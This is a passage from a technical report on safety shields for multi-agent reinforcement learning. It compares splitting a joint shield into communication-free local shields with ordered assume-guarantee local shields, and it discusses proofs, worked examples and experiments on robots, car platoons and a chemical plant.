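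One remedy is to require every look-ahead to end in a state from which the agents have a known way to stay safe, such as standing still. Brorholt and colleagues describe a related method, model-predictive shielding, which simulates the agent's next action and allows it only if a backup policy could keep the system safe afterwards. This method assumes an environment without random effects, and its multi-agent version relies on a central shield. On the grid maps, staying put is a safe backup, so the guarantee holds at every step, even with k = 1. For agents with momentum, the guarantee requires a proof that the agents merge their shields early enough and look far enough ahead.

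### Communication while running

A joint shield needs every agent's intended action before any agent moves. Factored shields need this information only from agents in or entering their region, but neighboring shields must also agree on each crossing within the same step. Agents with dynamic shields must detect when others are near and share their states with the merged shield. Melcer and colleagues point out that the joint and factored methods of 2021 assume instantaneous communication, which is unrealistic in many environments.

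Waiting for a confirmation protects against lost messages, but a moving car that is waiting for approval to cross a border has to start braking early enough to stop before the border in case no approval arrives.

Raju and colleagues had already tried limiting communication to nearby agents in 2019. Agents within a set distance of each other, directly or through a chain of other agents, form a group and share their planned paths for the next few steps. If two paths conflict, the agent with the lower priority searches for a new one. If it finds none, it may push other agents aside, except the one with the highest priority. An agent that reaches its goal drops in priority, so every agent eventually gets its turn.

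With a fixed look-ahead, the computing time per agent grows at most with the square of the number of agents. In a test with 50 agents on a 50-by-50 grid, resolving a potential collision took a few seconds per agent, whereas Raju and colleagues found joint shields infeasible for more than four agents on a 5-by-5 grid. Other agents' plans can delay an agent by up to n²ℓ steps, where n is the number of agents and ℓ is the look-ahead, or 7,500 steps for 50 agents and a look-ahead of three.

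Their proof assumes that every agent can stay in place, that actions have no random effects, that the map stays connected if any single link is removed, and that messages arrive immediately. Removing the last assumption requires coordinating the shields before the agents start running, either by splitting a finished joint shield or, as Adalat and colleagues do, by certifying the agents' guarantees to each other.

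## Splitting a joint shield into independent local shields

Robots that cannot exchange messages can benefit from a joint shield if the designer splits it into local shields, one per robot, before they start. In 2022, Melcer and colleagues published a method that turns any finished joint shield into a decentralized shield that enforces the same requirement without communication, but the robots usually lose some of the joint actions that the joint shield allowed.

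### Why a joint shield needs communication

Whether one agent's action is safe can depend on what the others do in the same step. Suppose safety requires that an even number of agents press a button. A single agent cannot tell whether pressing is safe, so the agents have to agree on a joint action before any of them acts. Yang and Yoshida, in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, attribute the safety problems of such systems to the fact that an agent's own choice does not determine the joint action.

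A shield with memory must also track its own state, which may depend on other agents' past actions. In an example from Melcer and colleagues, several agents each control a water valve. Every agent can observe the flow through every valve, but not whether another agent's valve is open. The flow through an open valve is random and sometimes zero. When no water flows through a valve, the other agents cannot tell whether it is closed, so they may lose track of the shield's state.

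Local shields avoid both problems if they have two properties. The first is that the joint actions allowed in each state form an action rectangle

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ,

where agent i chooses freely from its own set Rᵢ. Every combination of individually allowed actions is then an allowed joint action. For two agents, one can write the joint actions as a table with a row for each action of agent 1 and a column for each action of agent 2. An action rectangle consists of all the cells where certain rows and columns cross. Melcer and colleagues call a shield Cartesian if its allowed joint actions form a rectangle in every state.

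The second property is that every agent can work out the shield's next state from what it observes next. Melcer and colleagues assume that all agents make the same safety-relevant observation, which they call a label. For collision avoidance, the label can be the agents' relative positions. Let δ(a) be the shield state that follows joint action a, and L(g) the set of labels that can occur in shield state g. The shield is unambiguous if any two joint actions a and b that it allows in the same situation satisfy

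δ(a) = δ(b) or L(δ(a)) ∩ L(δ(b)) = ∅.

Either both joint actions lead to the same shield state, or the next label reveals which state the shield is in. A shield is always unambiguous if each label occurs in only one shield state or if the shield has no memory.

### Growing a rectangle from one safe joint action

A designer can trivially split any joint shield by picking, for every shield state and label, one joint action that the shield allows and prescribing it to the agents. This is safe, but it leaves the agents nothing to decide or learn.

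The method of Melcer and colleagues starts with one such joint action and adds as much freedom as it can. For every shield state and every label that can occur there, it goes through these steps:

1. Pick any allowed joint action (a₁, …, aₙ) and set Rᵢ = {aᵢ} for each agent.
2. Go through the agents one after another, and test each agent's remaining actions one at a time.
3. To test an action, list all the joint actions it would add, which are its combinations with everything the other agents may currently do.
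4. Add the action if the joint shield allows all these combinations and none of them makes the next shield state ambiguous. Otherwise reject it.

The method never has to test a rejected action again, because the sets only grow and a later test would include the same bad combination. For the same reason, no single action can be added to the finished rectangle, although a different starting point may lead to a larger one.

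Take the blue and the orange robot from the corridor example, in neighboring cells away from the walls, with blue on the left. Each can move left, move right or stay. The joint shield forbids three of the nine joint actions: (right, left), (stay, left) and (right, stay), with blue's action first. Starting from (stay, stay) and testing blue's actions first, the method proceeds as follows:

| Action tested | Joint actions it would add | Result |
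|---|---|---|
| blue left | (left, stay) | added |
| blue right | (right, stay) | rejected |
| orange left | (left, left), (stay, left) | rejected because of (stay, left) |
| orange right | (left, right), (stay, right) | added |

Blue may now move left or stay, and orange may stay or move right. This keeps four of the six safe joint actions and removes the two in which both robots move in the same direction, (left, left) and (right, right).

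The result also depends on the order of the tests. If the method starts from (left, stay) and tests blue first, it finds the same four joint actions. If it tests orange first, orange may do anything but blue has to move left, which leaves only three joint actions.

The corridor shield is unambiguous because both robots observe their distance. In the valve example, the method can reject a safe action. Suppose the starting joint action keeps valve 2 closed, and the shield must track whether that valve is open. Opening it would lead to a different shield state, but in both states the agents may observe that no water flows. The method therefore rejects "open", and valve 2 stays closed in this situation. If the starting joint action had opened valve 2, the method would have rejected "close" instead. In both cases, the other agents know the valve's position because its agent has no choice.

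### The safety theorem and its premise

Melcer and colleagues prove that the local shields enforce everything the joint shield enforces, provided that every agent can take every action in every state of the environment. The proof goes step by step through a run, starting with all local shields in the same state as the joint shield. Each agent picks an action from its own set, so the joint action lies in the rectangle and the joint shield allows it. The next label then determines the next shield state, which is the same for every agent. Each agent always has an allowed action, because its set contains at least its part of the starting joint action.

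The method therefore succeeds whenever its input is a valid joint shield. If no joint shield exists, no decentralized shield exists either, because local shields that keep the system safe would together form a joint shield.

The premise about available actions is necessary. Melcer and colleagues construct an environment with two states that have the same label. The only possible joint action is (0, 1) in one state and (1, 0) in the other. A joint shield can allow both and forbid (0, 0) and (1, 1). A rectangle that contains (0, 1) and (1, 0) also contains the two forbidden pairs, so local shields can allow only one of the two possible joint actions. The agents then have no allowed action in the state that requires the other one. Grid maps satisfy the premise if a robot may try to drive into a wall and stays where it is when it does.

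The local shields also inherit any error in the joint shield. Melcer and colleagues report writing several versions of their environment models, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones. As with other shields that rely on teammates, the theorem's guarantee holds only while every agent obeys its own shield.

Splitting loses nothing if the joint shield is already Cartesian and unambiguous. If the joint actions it allows in some state are exactly A₁ × … × Aₙ, testing an action from Aᵢ adds only joint actions from this set, so the action passes. The method tests every action of every agent and ends with Rᵢ = Aᵢ. The decentralized shield therefore allows the same behavior as the joint shield and is maximally permissive, meaning that no other decentralized shield for the same joint shield allows everything this one allows and more. For other joint shields, Melcer and colleagues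 guarantee only that the result allows at least as much as the trivial solution.

### Three cases in which a rectangle loses safe actions

The first case is the earlier example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and only (1, 1) is unsafe. The joint shield allows the other three pairs. No safe rectangle contains all three, because any rectangle that includes (1, 0) and (0, 1) also includes (1, 1). The greedy method keeps two pairs. If it starts from (1, 0), agent 1 may choose freely and agent 2 must play 0. If it starts from (0, 1), the roles are reversed. If it starts from (0, 0), the agent whose actions it tests first gets the free choice.

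A designer could also compute each agent's mask separately and allow an action only if it is safe whatever the teammate does. Adalat and colleagues show that this leaves only (0, 0), because playing 1 is unsafe for either agent if the other might also play 1. The greedy method keeps one more pair because it checks the second agent's actions only against those the first is allowed to take.

Suppose that n robots stand around a crossing with room for one, and each can enter or wait. The joint shield allows n + 1 joint actions: all robots wait, or one of them enters. A rectangle can give only one robot this choice, because if two were free to enter, both might. It therefore allows only two joint actions, however many robots there are. With ten robots, nine have to wait even if the tenth does not need to cross. The method builds a separate rectangle for every label, so if the label includes a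 clock that all robots can read, a different robot can have the choice at each time. There are still only two joint actions at any moment. With three or more robots, separate masks allow nothing, because even waiting is unsafe if two other robots might enter.

The loss is greatest when the number of agents that act must be even. Half of all joint actions, or 2ⁿ⁻¹, satisfy this requirement. Changing any one agent's action makes the number odd, so the method rejects every action it tests and ends with only the joint action it started from, as the trivial solution does. Separate masks again allow nothing, because every action is unsafe for some choice of actions by the teammates.

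| Requirement | Joint shield | Greedy splitting | Masks safe against every teammate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, not both 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| At most one of ten agents acts | 11 | 2 | none |
| An even number of ten agents acts | 512 | 1 | none |

Separate masks sometimes do not exist in more realistic settings either. Adalat and colleagues found that no such masks exist for their chosen requirements in three of their six test environments.

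The greedy method finds one rectangle without searching for the best. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) describes how to list all the rectangles to which no action can safely be added. The algorithm starts by allowing every joint action. Whenever a rectangle contains an unsafe joint action, the algorithm replaces it with smaller rectangles, each of which removes a different agent's part of that joint action. It then discards any rectangle contained in another. For two agents that may not both play 1, this produces the two rectangles above. For the crossing, it produces n rectangles, one for each robot that could have the choice. For the even-number requirement, it produces 2ⁿ⁻¹ rectangles, each with a single joint action. The list depends only on which joint actions are safe, so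 a program can reuse it for all states with the same safe joint actions.

### How much the method kept in experiments

Melcer and colleagues tested the 2022 method on the four grid maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had used for factored shields. Two robots had to swap positions without colliding. Each had five actions, so there were 25 joint actions. On average over the shield's states, the joint shield allowed 23.30 of them and the split shield allowed 22.07, or 95% as many.

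This average includes states in which the robots are too far apart to collide, where splitting the joint shield loses nothing because it allows every joint action. The share is lower when the robots are close. If one empty cell lies directly between them, the only unsafe joint action is for both to enter it. The joint shield allows the other 24 joint actions, but local shields have to bar one robot from the cell, which leaves 4 × 5 = 20, or 83%. If the robots are diagonal neighbors, both can reach the same two cells. The joint shield then allows 23 joint actions, of which the greedy method keeps 16 or 15, depending on where it starts.

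The robots learned independently with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term reward of each action from experience. The table gives their average reward over ten runs, after 2.5 million training steps. In the third column of results, the robots trained with the joint shield but used the local shields in the test.

| Map, starting positions | Joint shield | Local shields | Trained with joint, tested with local | No shield | Violations in 100 episodes, no shield |
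|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR, fixed | 90.4 | 89.9 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 12.3 |
| MIT, fixed | 72.0 | 71.6 | 72.0 | 72.8 | 0 |
| Pentagon, fixed | 89.0 | 82.0 | 87.8 | 89.7 | 4.8 |
| SUNY, fixed | 83.3 | 86.6 | 83.3 | 86.2 | 0 |
| ISR, random | 78.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 | 83.6 | 2.0 |
| MIT, random | 82.6 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 81.4 | 0.4 |
| Pentagon, random | 88.4 | 80.3 | 87.8 | 89.1 | 0.9 |
| SUNY, random | 78.1 | 73.1 | 77.5 | 77.3 | 0.4 |

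Robots with either kind of shield never collided. Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither kind consistently yields more points and that most differences are within the margin of error. With random starting positions, however, robots with local shields earned about 8 points less on Pentagon and 5 less on SUNY. These two gaps look larger than the margin of error, since each is more than twice the standard error of the difference.

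The forbidden actions explain little of these gaps. Robots trained with the joint shield lost at most 1.2 points when they switched to the local shields for the test. The local shields therefore still permit good policies on these maps, and the lower scores must have arisen during training. A designer with a simulator could train the robots with the joint shield in simulation, where communication is not a constraint, and switch to the local shields before deployment.

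Removing the shields after training is a bad idea. On ISR with fixed starting positions, robots trained with the joint shield collided about 51 times in 100 episodes once it was removed, and those trained with local shields about 26 times. Robots trained without a shield collided only 12 times, presumably because they had experienced the consequences of a collision during training.

In the second test, two particles with momentum started 9 units apart in each direction and had to pass each other without colliding or moving more than 10 units apart in either direction. The joint shield allowed 21.67 joint actions on average and the split shield 20.81, or 96% as many. The particles learned with deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action.

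| Policy observes, starting positions | Joint shield | Local shields | No shield | Violations in 100 episodes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions and velocities, fixed | 91.6 | 91.6 | 90.7 | 3.0 |
| Positions and velocities, random | 94.6 | 94.6 | 93.7 | 2.8 |
| Positions only, fixed | 70.9 | 82.8 | 67.8 | 34.3 |
| Positions only, random | 70.8 | 80.5 | 33.2 | 115.7 |

When the policies observed only positions, unshielded particles starting from random states violated the requirement about once per episode. The shields also observed only positions, but they had memory and could infer velocity from the change in position, so they prevented every violation.

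Surprisingly, the particles earned more with local shields than with the joint shield, even though the joint shield allows more actions. Melcer and colleagues suggested an explanation in 2024. A local shield always allows an agent the same actions after the same observations, whereas a joint shield may allow an action at one time and block it at another because the other agent chose differently. To an agent that learns on its own, the environment's rules then seem to keep changing, which could cancel out the benefit of having more actions.

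The advantage may also be specific to that experiment. Melcer and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with random starts, 50 runs per setting, and less weight on later rewards. The joint shield was slightly ahead in all three environments (31.1 to 29.4 on the grid maps, 51.7 to 51.3 for particles with known velocities, and 29.7 to 26.0 for particles without known velocities), but the differences are within the uncertainty of the runs.

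### Who gets the right of way

When two agents compete for the same cell, the method gives one of them what Melcer and colleagues call the right of way. The higher-priority agent cannot leave the other without a safe action, but otherwise the lower-priority agent has to allow for anything the higher-priority agent might do. If blue has the right of way to the empty cell between the robots, orange has to stay out of it even when blue is about to move away.

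This can block a robot forever. Suppose blue has the right of way wherever the two compete and stays at its target permanently. Orange cannot enter any of the four cells next to blue, because blue's local shield would still allow blue to move there. If orange's target is one of these cells, orange can never reach it. A joint shield would let orange enter the cell as soon as blue chose to stay where it is.

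The effect on reward depends on which agent gets priority. If the team earns most from (1, 0) in the first of the three cases, it can still play this pair only if agent 1 has the free choice. The joint shield contains no information about rewards, so the method has no basis for choosing between the agents.

Melcer and colleagues suggest shuffling the order of the agents each time the method builds a rectangle. This spreads priority among the agents, but it doesn't enlarge the rectangles or direct priority to where it is most useful. They acknowledge that such arbitrary choices could affect performance and propose developing measures of permissiveness to guide the choices. Adalat and colleagues instead let the agents exchange certified promises in advance and choose among these by the reward the team earns.

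### The joint shield must still be computed

The method removes communication but not the computation needed for synthesis, because it starts from a finished joint shield. In the grid experiment, computing and splitting the shield took 273 seconds, with splitting taking less than 30 of them. In the particle experiment, the whole process took 326 seconds, and the joint shield had 170,348 states before Melcer and colleagues removed duplicate and unreachable ones.

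Both experiments involved only two agents. The method requires a joint shield to split, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute one for more than two agents on the same maps. Using relative positions makes the game smaller, but it still grows rapidly as agents are added. On a map of 10 by 23 cells, two robots can have at most 19 × 45 = 855 relative positions, three robots about 731,000 and four about 625 million. It is also unknown what share of joint actions would remain after the split with more agents, but the crossing example suggests that it could fall sharply wherever many robots compete for the same space.

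Splitting takes time proportional to the size of the joint shield, which grows with the number of joint actions. With ten robots and five actions each, the greedy method may have to check millions of joint actions for a single state. A shortcut for computing joint shields would therefore help the method handle large teams only if it avoided listing joint actions as well as joint states.

The finished local shields take up less memory than the joint shield. For four robots on a grid of 10 by 10 cells, a table of allowed joint actions needs 625 bits for each of the 100 million joint states, or 7.8 gigabytes. A local shield needs 5 bits per joint state, or 62.5 megabytes. But each robot's table still covers the positions of all four robots, so each robot has to observe the other three. To save synthesis time as well, a designer has to compute each local shield from a smaller model, without building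 the joint shield first.

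## Local shields that rely on other agents' guarantees in a fixed order

A designer can compute each local shield without a joint shield, using a game that contains only the variables its agent observes. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling did this for teams of nine and ten agents, whose joint games were far too large to solve. But in this smaller game, an agent often has no way to stay safe, because its teammates may do anything. The method therefore puts the agents in a fixed order and lets each rely only on guarantees that the shields of earlier agents enforce.

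### Projecting the game onto one agent

A full state s lists the values of all variables. The projection prjᵢ(s) keeps only the values that agent i observes. In agent i's local game, the states are these observations and the actions are agent i's own. The game has a step from observation o to observation o′ under action b exactly when some joint action in which agent i plays b can lead from a full state with observation o to one with observation o′.

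Like a cell in a grid abstraction, a local state stands for every full state that looks the same to the agent. The environment chooses which of these full states the system is in and what all the other agents do. For ten cars in a row, the full state has 19 variables (ten speeds and nine distances). A car that observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them needs a game with only three variables and no joint actions.

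The designer also has to decide which observations count as safe. The ordinary projection of a safe set φ accepts an observation if at least one safe state produces it:

prjᵢ(φ) = { prjᵢ(s) : s is in φ }.

Brorholt and colleagues show with a two-bit example that this is unsound. Both bits start at 0. In one move, each of two agents either keeps its own bit at 0 or sets it to 1, and only the state (1, 1) is unsafe. Agent 1 observes only the first bit. The value 1 occurs in the safe state (1, 0), so it counts as safe under the ordinary projection, and agent 1's local shield allows setting the bit. Agent 2's shield likewise allows setting the second bit. If both agents set their bits, the system reaches (1, 1) even though each has obeyed its shield.

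The restricted projection accepts an observation only if every state that produces it is safe:

{ o : every s with prjᵢ(s) = o is in φ }.

It rejects the value 1, because (1, 1) also produces it, so both agents have to leave their bits unchanged. This is safe but allows only one of the three safe joint actions. The two projections are the same when the requirement concerns only variables the agent observes, such as the distance to the car ahead.

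With the restricted projection, agent i can enforce its own requirement φᵢ alone by obeying its local shield. Suppose it obeys the shield and the full system still reaches a state outside φᵢ. Dropping the unobserved variables from every state of this run gives a run of the local game in which the local shield allowed every action. The last observation of that run is outside the restricted projection, because at least one state that produces it is unsafe. The local shield therefore failed to keep its own game safe, which contradicts its definition.

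The projection theorem follows directly. It states that if the global requirement is the intersection of φ₁, …, φₙ and every agent i has a local shield for φᵢ, the local shields together enforce the global requirement. Brorholt and colleagues call this combination a distributed shield. In this report's terms, it is a decentralized shield whose allowed joint actions form an action rectangle in every state. Shields for separate requirements can leave an agent with no action that they all allow, but these local shields cannot conflict in that way because each restricts a different agent. As in the splitting method, this assumes that the environment accepts every combination of individual actions.

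### A car cannot protect itself from the car behind

Local shields often do not exist, and the theorem is then of little use. In the car platoon that Brorholt and colleagues studied, the environment controls the front car and an agent controls each of the others. Every gap between neighboring cars must stay above 0 and below 200 meters.

Suppose the middle of three cars is required to keep both the gap in front and the gap behind safe. In its local game, the environment controls the car behind and may keep accelerating it. The middle car can then avoid being hit only by speeding up, until it hits the front car. Its requirement is therefore unrealizable, although the two agents could easily keep both gaps safe together.

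The middle car lacks coordination, which Brorholt and colleagues use to mean an advance agreement about "who does what", without exchanging messages while driving. Here each car can take responsibility for the gap in front of it. The last car can keep its gap whatever the middle car does, as long as it can brake as hard as the middle car and starts far enough back. The middle car can then rely on this guarantee and has to control only the gap to the front car.

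### The ordered assume-guarantee theorem

Assume-guarantee reasoning, a standard technique for verifying programs part by part, makes this precise. The designer numbers the agents from 1 to n and writes a guarantee φᵢ for each, which is a set of states. Together, the guarantees must imply the global requirement, but they may be stricter. Agent 1 relies on no guarantees, agent 2 may rely on φ₁, agent 3 on φ₁ and φ₂, and so on. In the platoon, the numbering starts with the last car.

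Let Tᵢ be the full system after the removal of every joint action that the most permissive shield for φ₁ ∩ … ∩ φᵢ₋₁ forbids. For agent 1, nothing is removed. The theorem requires that agent i's local shield enforce φᵢ in the projection of Tᵢ, again with the restricted projection as the safe set. If all agents have such shields, the shields together enforce all the guarantees in the real system. The proof takes the agents in order:

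1. Agent 1's shield works in the projection of the full system, so it keeps φ₁ whatever the other agents do.
2. Suppose agents 1 to i − 1 together keep their guarantees. Their local shields then form a sound shield for φ₁ ∩ … ∩ φᵢ₋₁. The most permissive shield for these guarantees allows everything they allow, so Tᵢ contains all the team's real behavior.
3. Agent i's shield keeps φᵢ in Tᵢ. The real team has at most the runs that Tᵢ has, so the shield keeps φᵢ there too.
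4. Agents 1 to i now keep their guarantees, and the argument moves on to agent i + 1.

Step 2 uses only guarantees that the proof has already established. Without an order, two agents could each justify an action with the other's guarantee, and neither guarantee would have a proof of its own. This can happen in a variant of the two-bit example where both agents observe both bits and both guarantee that the system never reaches (1, 1).

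| What the agents rely on | Agent 1 may | Agent 2 may | Possible joint actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | leave its bit | leave its bit | 1, safe |
| Each on the other | leave or set its bit | leave or set its bit | 4, one of them unsafe |
| Agent 2 on agent 1 | leave its bit | leave or set its bit | 2, both safe |

In the second row, each agent's game leaves out the joint action in which both set their bits, because the other agent has supposedly guaranteed that it never happens. Setting a bit then looks harmless to both. In the third row, agent 1 has to allow for any move by agent 2, so it does not set its bit. Agent 2 can rely on that and choose freely. The result is the same as with greedy splitting, with priority going to the agent later in the order.

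An assumption removes steps from the local game but does not make an unsafe observation safe. If each agent observes only its own bit, the restricted projection still rejects the value 1 for agent 2, whatever agent 1 has guaranteed. The designer then has to change the guarantees. Agent 1 can guarantee that its bit stays at 0, which already implies the global requirement, so agent 2 needs no obligation. This again keeps two joint actions.

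### Where the assumed behavior comes from

Applying the theorem literally would require the computation that the method is meant to avoid. Tᵢ depends on a most permissive shield for the full system, and for the last agent this shield covers the guarantees of all the others. Brorholt and colleagues use the most permissive shield in the theorem because it is unique.

A designer does not need to compute the projection of Tᵢ, because the reasoning in step 3 works for any local model that contains at least the steps in that projection. A shield that wins against extra steps also wins without them. The designer can write the earlier guarantees directly into agent i's local model and include extra behavior wherever their exact consequences are unclear, which only makes the shield less permissive.

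One example of such a model is the second test system, a chemical plant with ten production units. Each unit has a storage tank that must hold less than 50 liters. Every half second, the unit's agent opens or closes its three inflow valves, but it cannot close the unit's one or two outgoing pipes. Units 1 to 3 buy all their material from outside suppliers. The other units can also draw free material from upstream units, and units 9 and 10 supply two consumers and must never run empty. Each open pipe carries between 2.15 and 3.15 liters per second. An agent observes its own volume and a shared timer.

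Unit 9 has one outside supplier, but its consumer can draw through two pipes. In the worst case, 6.3 liters per second flow out and only 2.15 come in from the supplier. If the units that feed unit 9 can run dry, their pipes may deliver nothing, and a full tank then lasts only about 12 seconds. Unit 9 therefore has no local shield of its own.

Brorholt and colleagues have every unit guarantee that its volume stays above 0 and below 50 liters. Units 4 and 5 rely on units 1 to 3 not running out, and the chain continues down to units 9 and 10. In unit 9's local model, the upstream guarantee means that every open inflow pipe delivers at least 2.15 liters per second. Three open pipes together deliver at least 6.45 liters per second, slightly more than the 6.3 that can flow out.

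These rates are enough to work out by hand the most permissive local shield for a unit with two outgoing pipes. An open pipe carries between 1.075 and 1.575 liters in half a second. The shield must account for both outgoing pipes running at full flow when the tank is low, and for no outflow when the tank is nearly full.

| Open inflow valves | Allowed if the volume is above | and below |
|---|---|---|
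| 0 | 3.15 liters | 50 liters |
| 1 | 2.075 liters | 48.425 liters |
| 2 | 1 liter | 46.85 liters |
| 3 | 0 liters | 45.275 liters |

The shield allows the agent at least one action at every volume between 0 and 50 liters, and any action between 3.15 and 45.275 liters. It does not include the other nine volumes, which matter only through the lower bound on the inflow.

A hand-written model can also get that bound wrong. If a nearly empty tank actually delivered only 1.5 liters per second, unit 9 could run dry even though the upstream unit met its guarantee of never running empty. The local model would lack a step that the real system can take, so the theorem would no longer apply.

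### Hours of computation reduced to seconds

Brorholt and colleagues abandoned the computation of a joint shield for three cars, which would have taken more than two weeks at the pace of its first 12 hours. A local shield for the same range of gaps took 6.5 seconds. When they cut the largest gap to 50 meters, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the local shields took 3 seconds, about 1,500 times less.

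The same local shield works for all nine agents in a platoon of ten cars, because each has the same three variables and the same requirement. Adding more cars would therefore not increase the synthesis time. The shield also does not depend on how the car ahead chooses its actions. The front car in the model brakes with probability 1/2 above 10 meters per second and 1/3 at lower forward speeds, but the safety game does not use these probabilities. An agent's car can take the front car's place as long as it does nothing that the front car could not do.

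The plant needed only two local shields, one for units with a single outgoing pipe and one for units with two, and computing them took less than a second. Brorholt and colleagues count 9 actions per unit, which gives 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, joint actions. Three valves that are either open or closed have only 8 settings, which would give 8¹⁰, or about 1.1 billion, joint actions, but a joint shield is infeasible with either number.

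Both test systems had discretized states. For systems with continuous states, a designer could compute each local shield on a grid. *Personal Website of Astrid Horn Brorholt* summarizes a thesis that contains both the grid method and the multi-agent method and describes them as combinable. With 100 intervals per variable, a local grid for one car has a million boxes, compared with 10³⁸ for a single grid covering ten cars. But the ordered theorem requires sound local shields, so if sampling misses a step in one agent's grid, the guarantees of that agent and of every agent that relies on it are no longer proven.

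### Safe behavior that the local shields forbid

Brorholt and colleagues compare the computing times of the joint and local shields for three cars but do not report how many actions each shield allows. The local shields must be stricter in some states. Suppose two agents' cars are almost touching and driving fast at the same speed. A joint shield can allow both to hold their speed, because it checks both actions before either car moves. The rear car's local shield has to make it brake in case the car ahead brakes in the same step.

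In the plant, the local guarantees forbid more than the global requirement does, because they are kept simple enough for other units to rely on. The global requirement lets units 1 to 8 run empty as long as units 9 and 10 do not, so a joint shield could let unit 1 wait for a lower price with an empty tank while other units supply the consumers. Under the local guarantees, unit 1 has to buy in time to keep some material in stock, whatever the price.

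### Training the agents one after another

Shields make the team safe, but the agents must still learn to perform well. When several agents learn at once, each one's teammates keep changing their behavior. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this problem with cascading learning, which trains the agents one at a time.

The method first determines which agents depend on which. Agent i depends on agent j if a change in agent j's policy can change the probabilities of what agent i observes. The method then picks an agent that depends on no untrained agent and trains it while the other untrained agents act at random. It fixes the resulting policy and goes on to the next agent. If all the remaining agents depend on untrained teammates, as happens when the dependencies form a cycle, the method stops with an error.

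A car's three variables depend only on that car and the cars ahead, so training starts with the agent closest to the front. In the plant, the units train in the order 10, 9, 8 and so on, the reverse of the order of the guarantees. How much unit 6 has to supply depends on how much the units below it draw, so those units have to learn first. Without shields, the units that unit 6 feeds would also depend on it, because an empty tank there would affect them. The guarantees remove this circular dependence by ruling out empty tanks.

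Training in this order lets each agent learn under the same conditions it will face in use. The agents it depends on already have their final policies, and those that learn later cannot affect what it observes. Brorholt and colleagues prove that, for a given policy, every sequence of observations and actions has the same probability in training as in the finished team.

They also prove that the finished policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no change to them can lower one agent's cost without raising another's. The proof assumes that each agent's training finds that agent's unique lowest-cost policy. If the team's policies change, the cost rises for the first agent in the training order whose policy differs, because everything that agent depends on is the same as before and its old policy was the only best one.

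Both assumptions are strong. A learning algorithm with a limited number of episodes may not find the best policy, and several policies can tie for best. Suppose a smooth and a jerky driving style are equally good for the first car, but the jerky style makes it harder for the others to follow closely. The first car may learn the jerky style, although it could help the others by driving smoothly without doing any worse itself.

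A Pareto-optimal outcome can also be poor for the team. If the jerky style lowers the first car's cost by 1 unit and raises the others' total cost by 5, the first car will learn it. The outcome is Pareto optimal because smooth driving would raise the first car's cost, but the team's total cost is 4 units higher than necessary. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that each agent optimizes only its own cost and that the total may be worse as a result.

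### How well the trained teams performed

In the platoon, an agent's cost is the sum of its distances to the car ahead over 100 seconds, so the cars should drive as close together as is safe. In the plant, the cost is the price of the purchased material. Brorholt and colleagues compared cascading learning with a single policy that controls all agents, using the same shields and total number of training episodes. They also trained unshielded agents with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimization. The table lists the lowest costs they report, except for the single policy in the platoon, which hardly improved on random shielded driving.

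| System | One policy for all, shielded | Cascading learning, shielded | MAPPO, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cars | slightly below 71,871 | 26,435 | 16,854 |
| Chemical plant | 292 | 172 | 291 |

The single policy could in theory coordinate the cars better than separate policies, but more training did not help it, probably because it had to learn over the states and actions of all the cars at once. Since it used the same shield as the cascading agents, the large difference between them comes from how they learned.

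The best MAPPO policy for the platoon had a 36% lower cost than the best one from cascading learning. Brorholt and colleagues found that its cars drove very close together, at the risk of a crash. They had added a penalty of 1,600 for every unsafe step, after starting at 100 and doubling it until safety began to get worse again. The agents became safer with training, but many runs still ended in violations, and the cost often exceeded 100,000 even late in training. The shielded agents had no violations in the evaluation.

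Part of the 36% gap may come from the learning algorithms rather than the shields. The shielded cars learned with Uppaal Stratego, which refines a partition of the state space, while MAPPO trains neural networks, and Brorholt and colleagues ran MAPPO only without a shield. It is also unclear how much of the gap a joint shield could recover, because nobody could compute one for ten cars. In the plant, the shielded agents were safer and had lower costs, so a shield does not always raise the cost of the policies that agents find in limited training time.

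### When one agent breaks its guarantee

If agent i stops obeying its shield, the agents after it in the order may lose their protection. The agents before it keep theirs, because their shields don't rely on agent i and work whatever it does within the model. When several orders are possible, putting the least reliable agents last therefore limits how many others a fault can affect.

Suppose a plant unit with two outgoing pipes loses one of its three sources because the unit upstream has run dry. The remaining two sources deliver at least 4.3 liters per second, while up to 6.3 flow out, so a full tank can be empty after 25 seconds. The units further downstream then lose a source too. A unit with one outgoing pipe can cope with the loss, since at most 3.15 liters per second flow out of its tank. The theorem does not distinguish between these two cases, so a designer who wants to know how many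 failures the plant can withstand has to analyze the local models again.

In the platoon, each car's shield protects the gap in front without relying on how the car behind behaves. If one car loses its shield, the other cars can still keep their own gaps, but only as long as the unshielded car moves as modeled. In the model, a car slows down by at most 2 meters per second each second. A car that hits another stops far more abruptly, and the car behind it may then be too close to brake in time.

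### Guarantees written by hand

Brorholt and colleagues call finding suitable guarantees "an art" and wrote all of theirs by hand. The natural choices worked in both systems, but they can fail. If the upstream units guarantee only the global requirement, which is not to overflow, no shield exists for unit 9. If a unit with two outgoing pipes must guarantee that its volume never falls below 45 liters, no shield exists for that unit. At 45.5 liters, opening all three valves could make the tank overflow, and opening fewer could let the volume drop below 45.

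Neither mistake endangers the plant, because the synthesis finds no shield and the designer has to try other guarantees. Brorholt and colleagues suggest automating this search by trial and error, for example with a genetic algorithm. They expect it to be harder than in ordinary program verification, where the components already exist, because here the agents' policies do not exist yet.

### Compared with splitting a joint shield

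Brorholt and colleagues present their approach as a first, but they do not cite Melcer and colleagues, who made a similar claim in 2022. Melcer and colleagues already had communication-free local shields with a safety proof, but their method could not have handled the platoon because it needs the joint shield first. Brorholt and colleagues added a way to compute local shields with an absolute guarantee by solving only small games.

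Melcer and colleagues' method requires a label that every agent can work out for itself, and they say it does not cover environments with highly asymmetric observations. The plant is one such environment because the timer is the only thing all ten agents observe. The ordered method needs no common label because each local shield uses only its own agent's observations.

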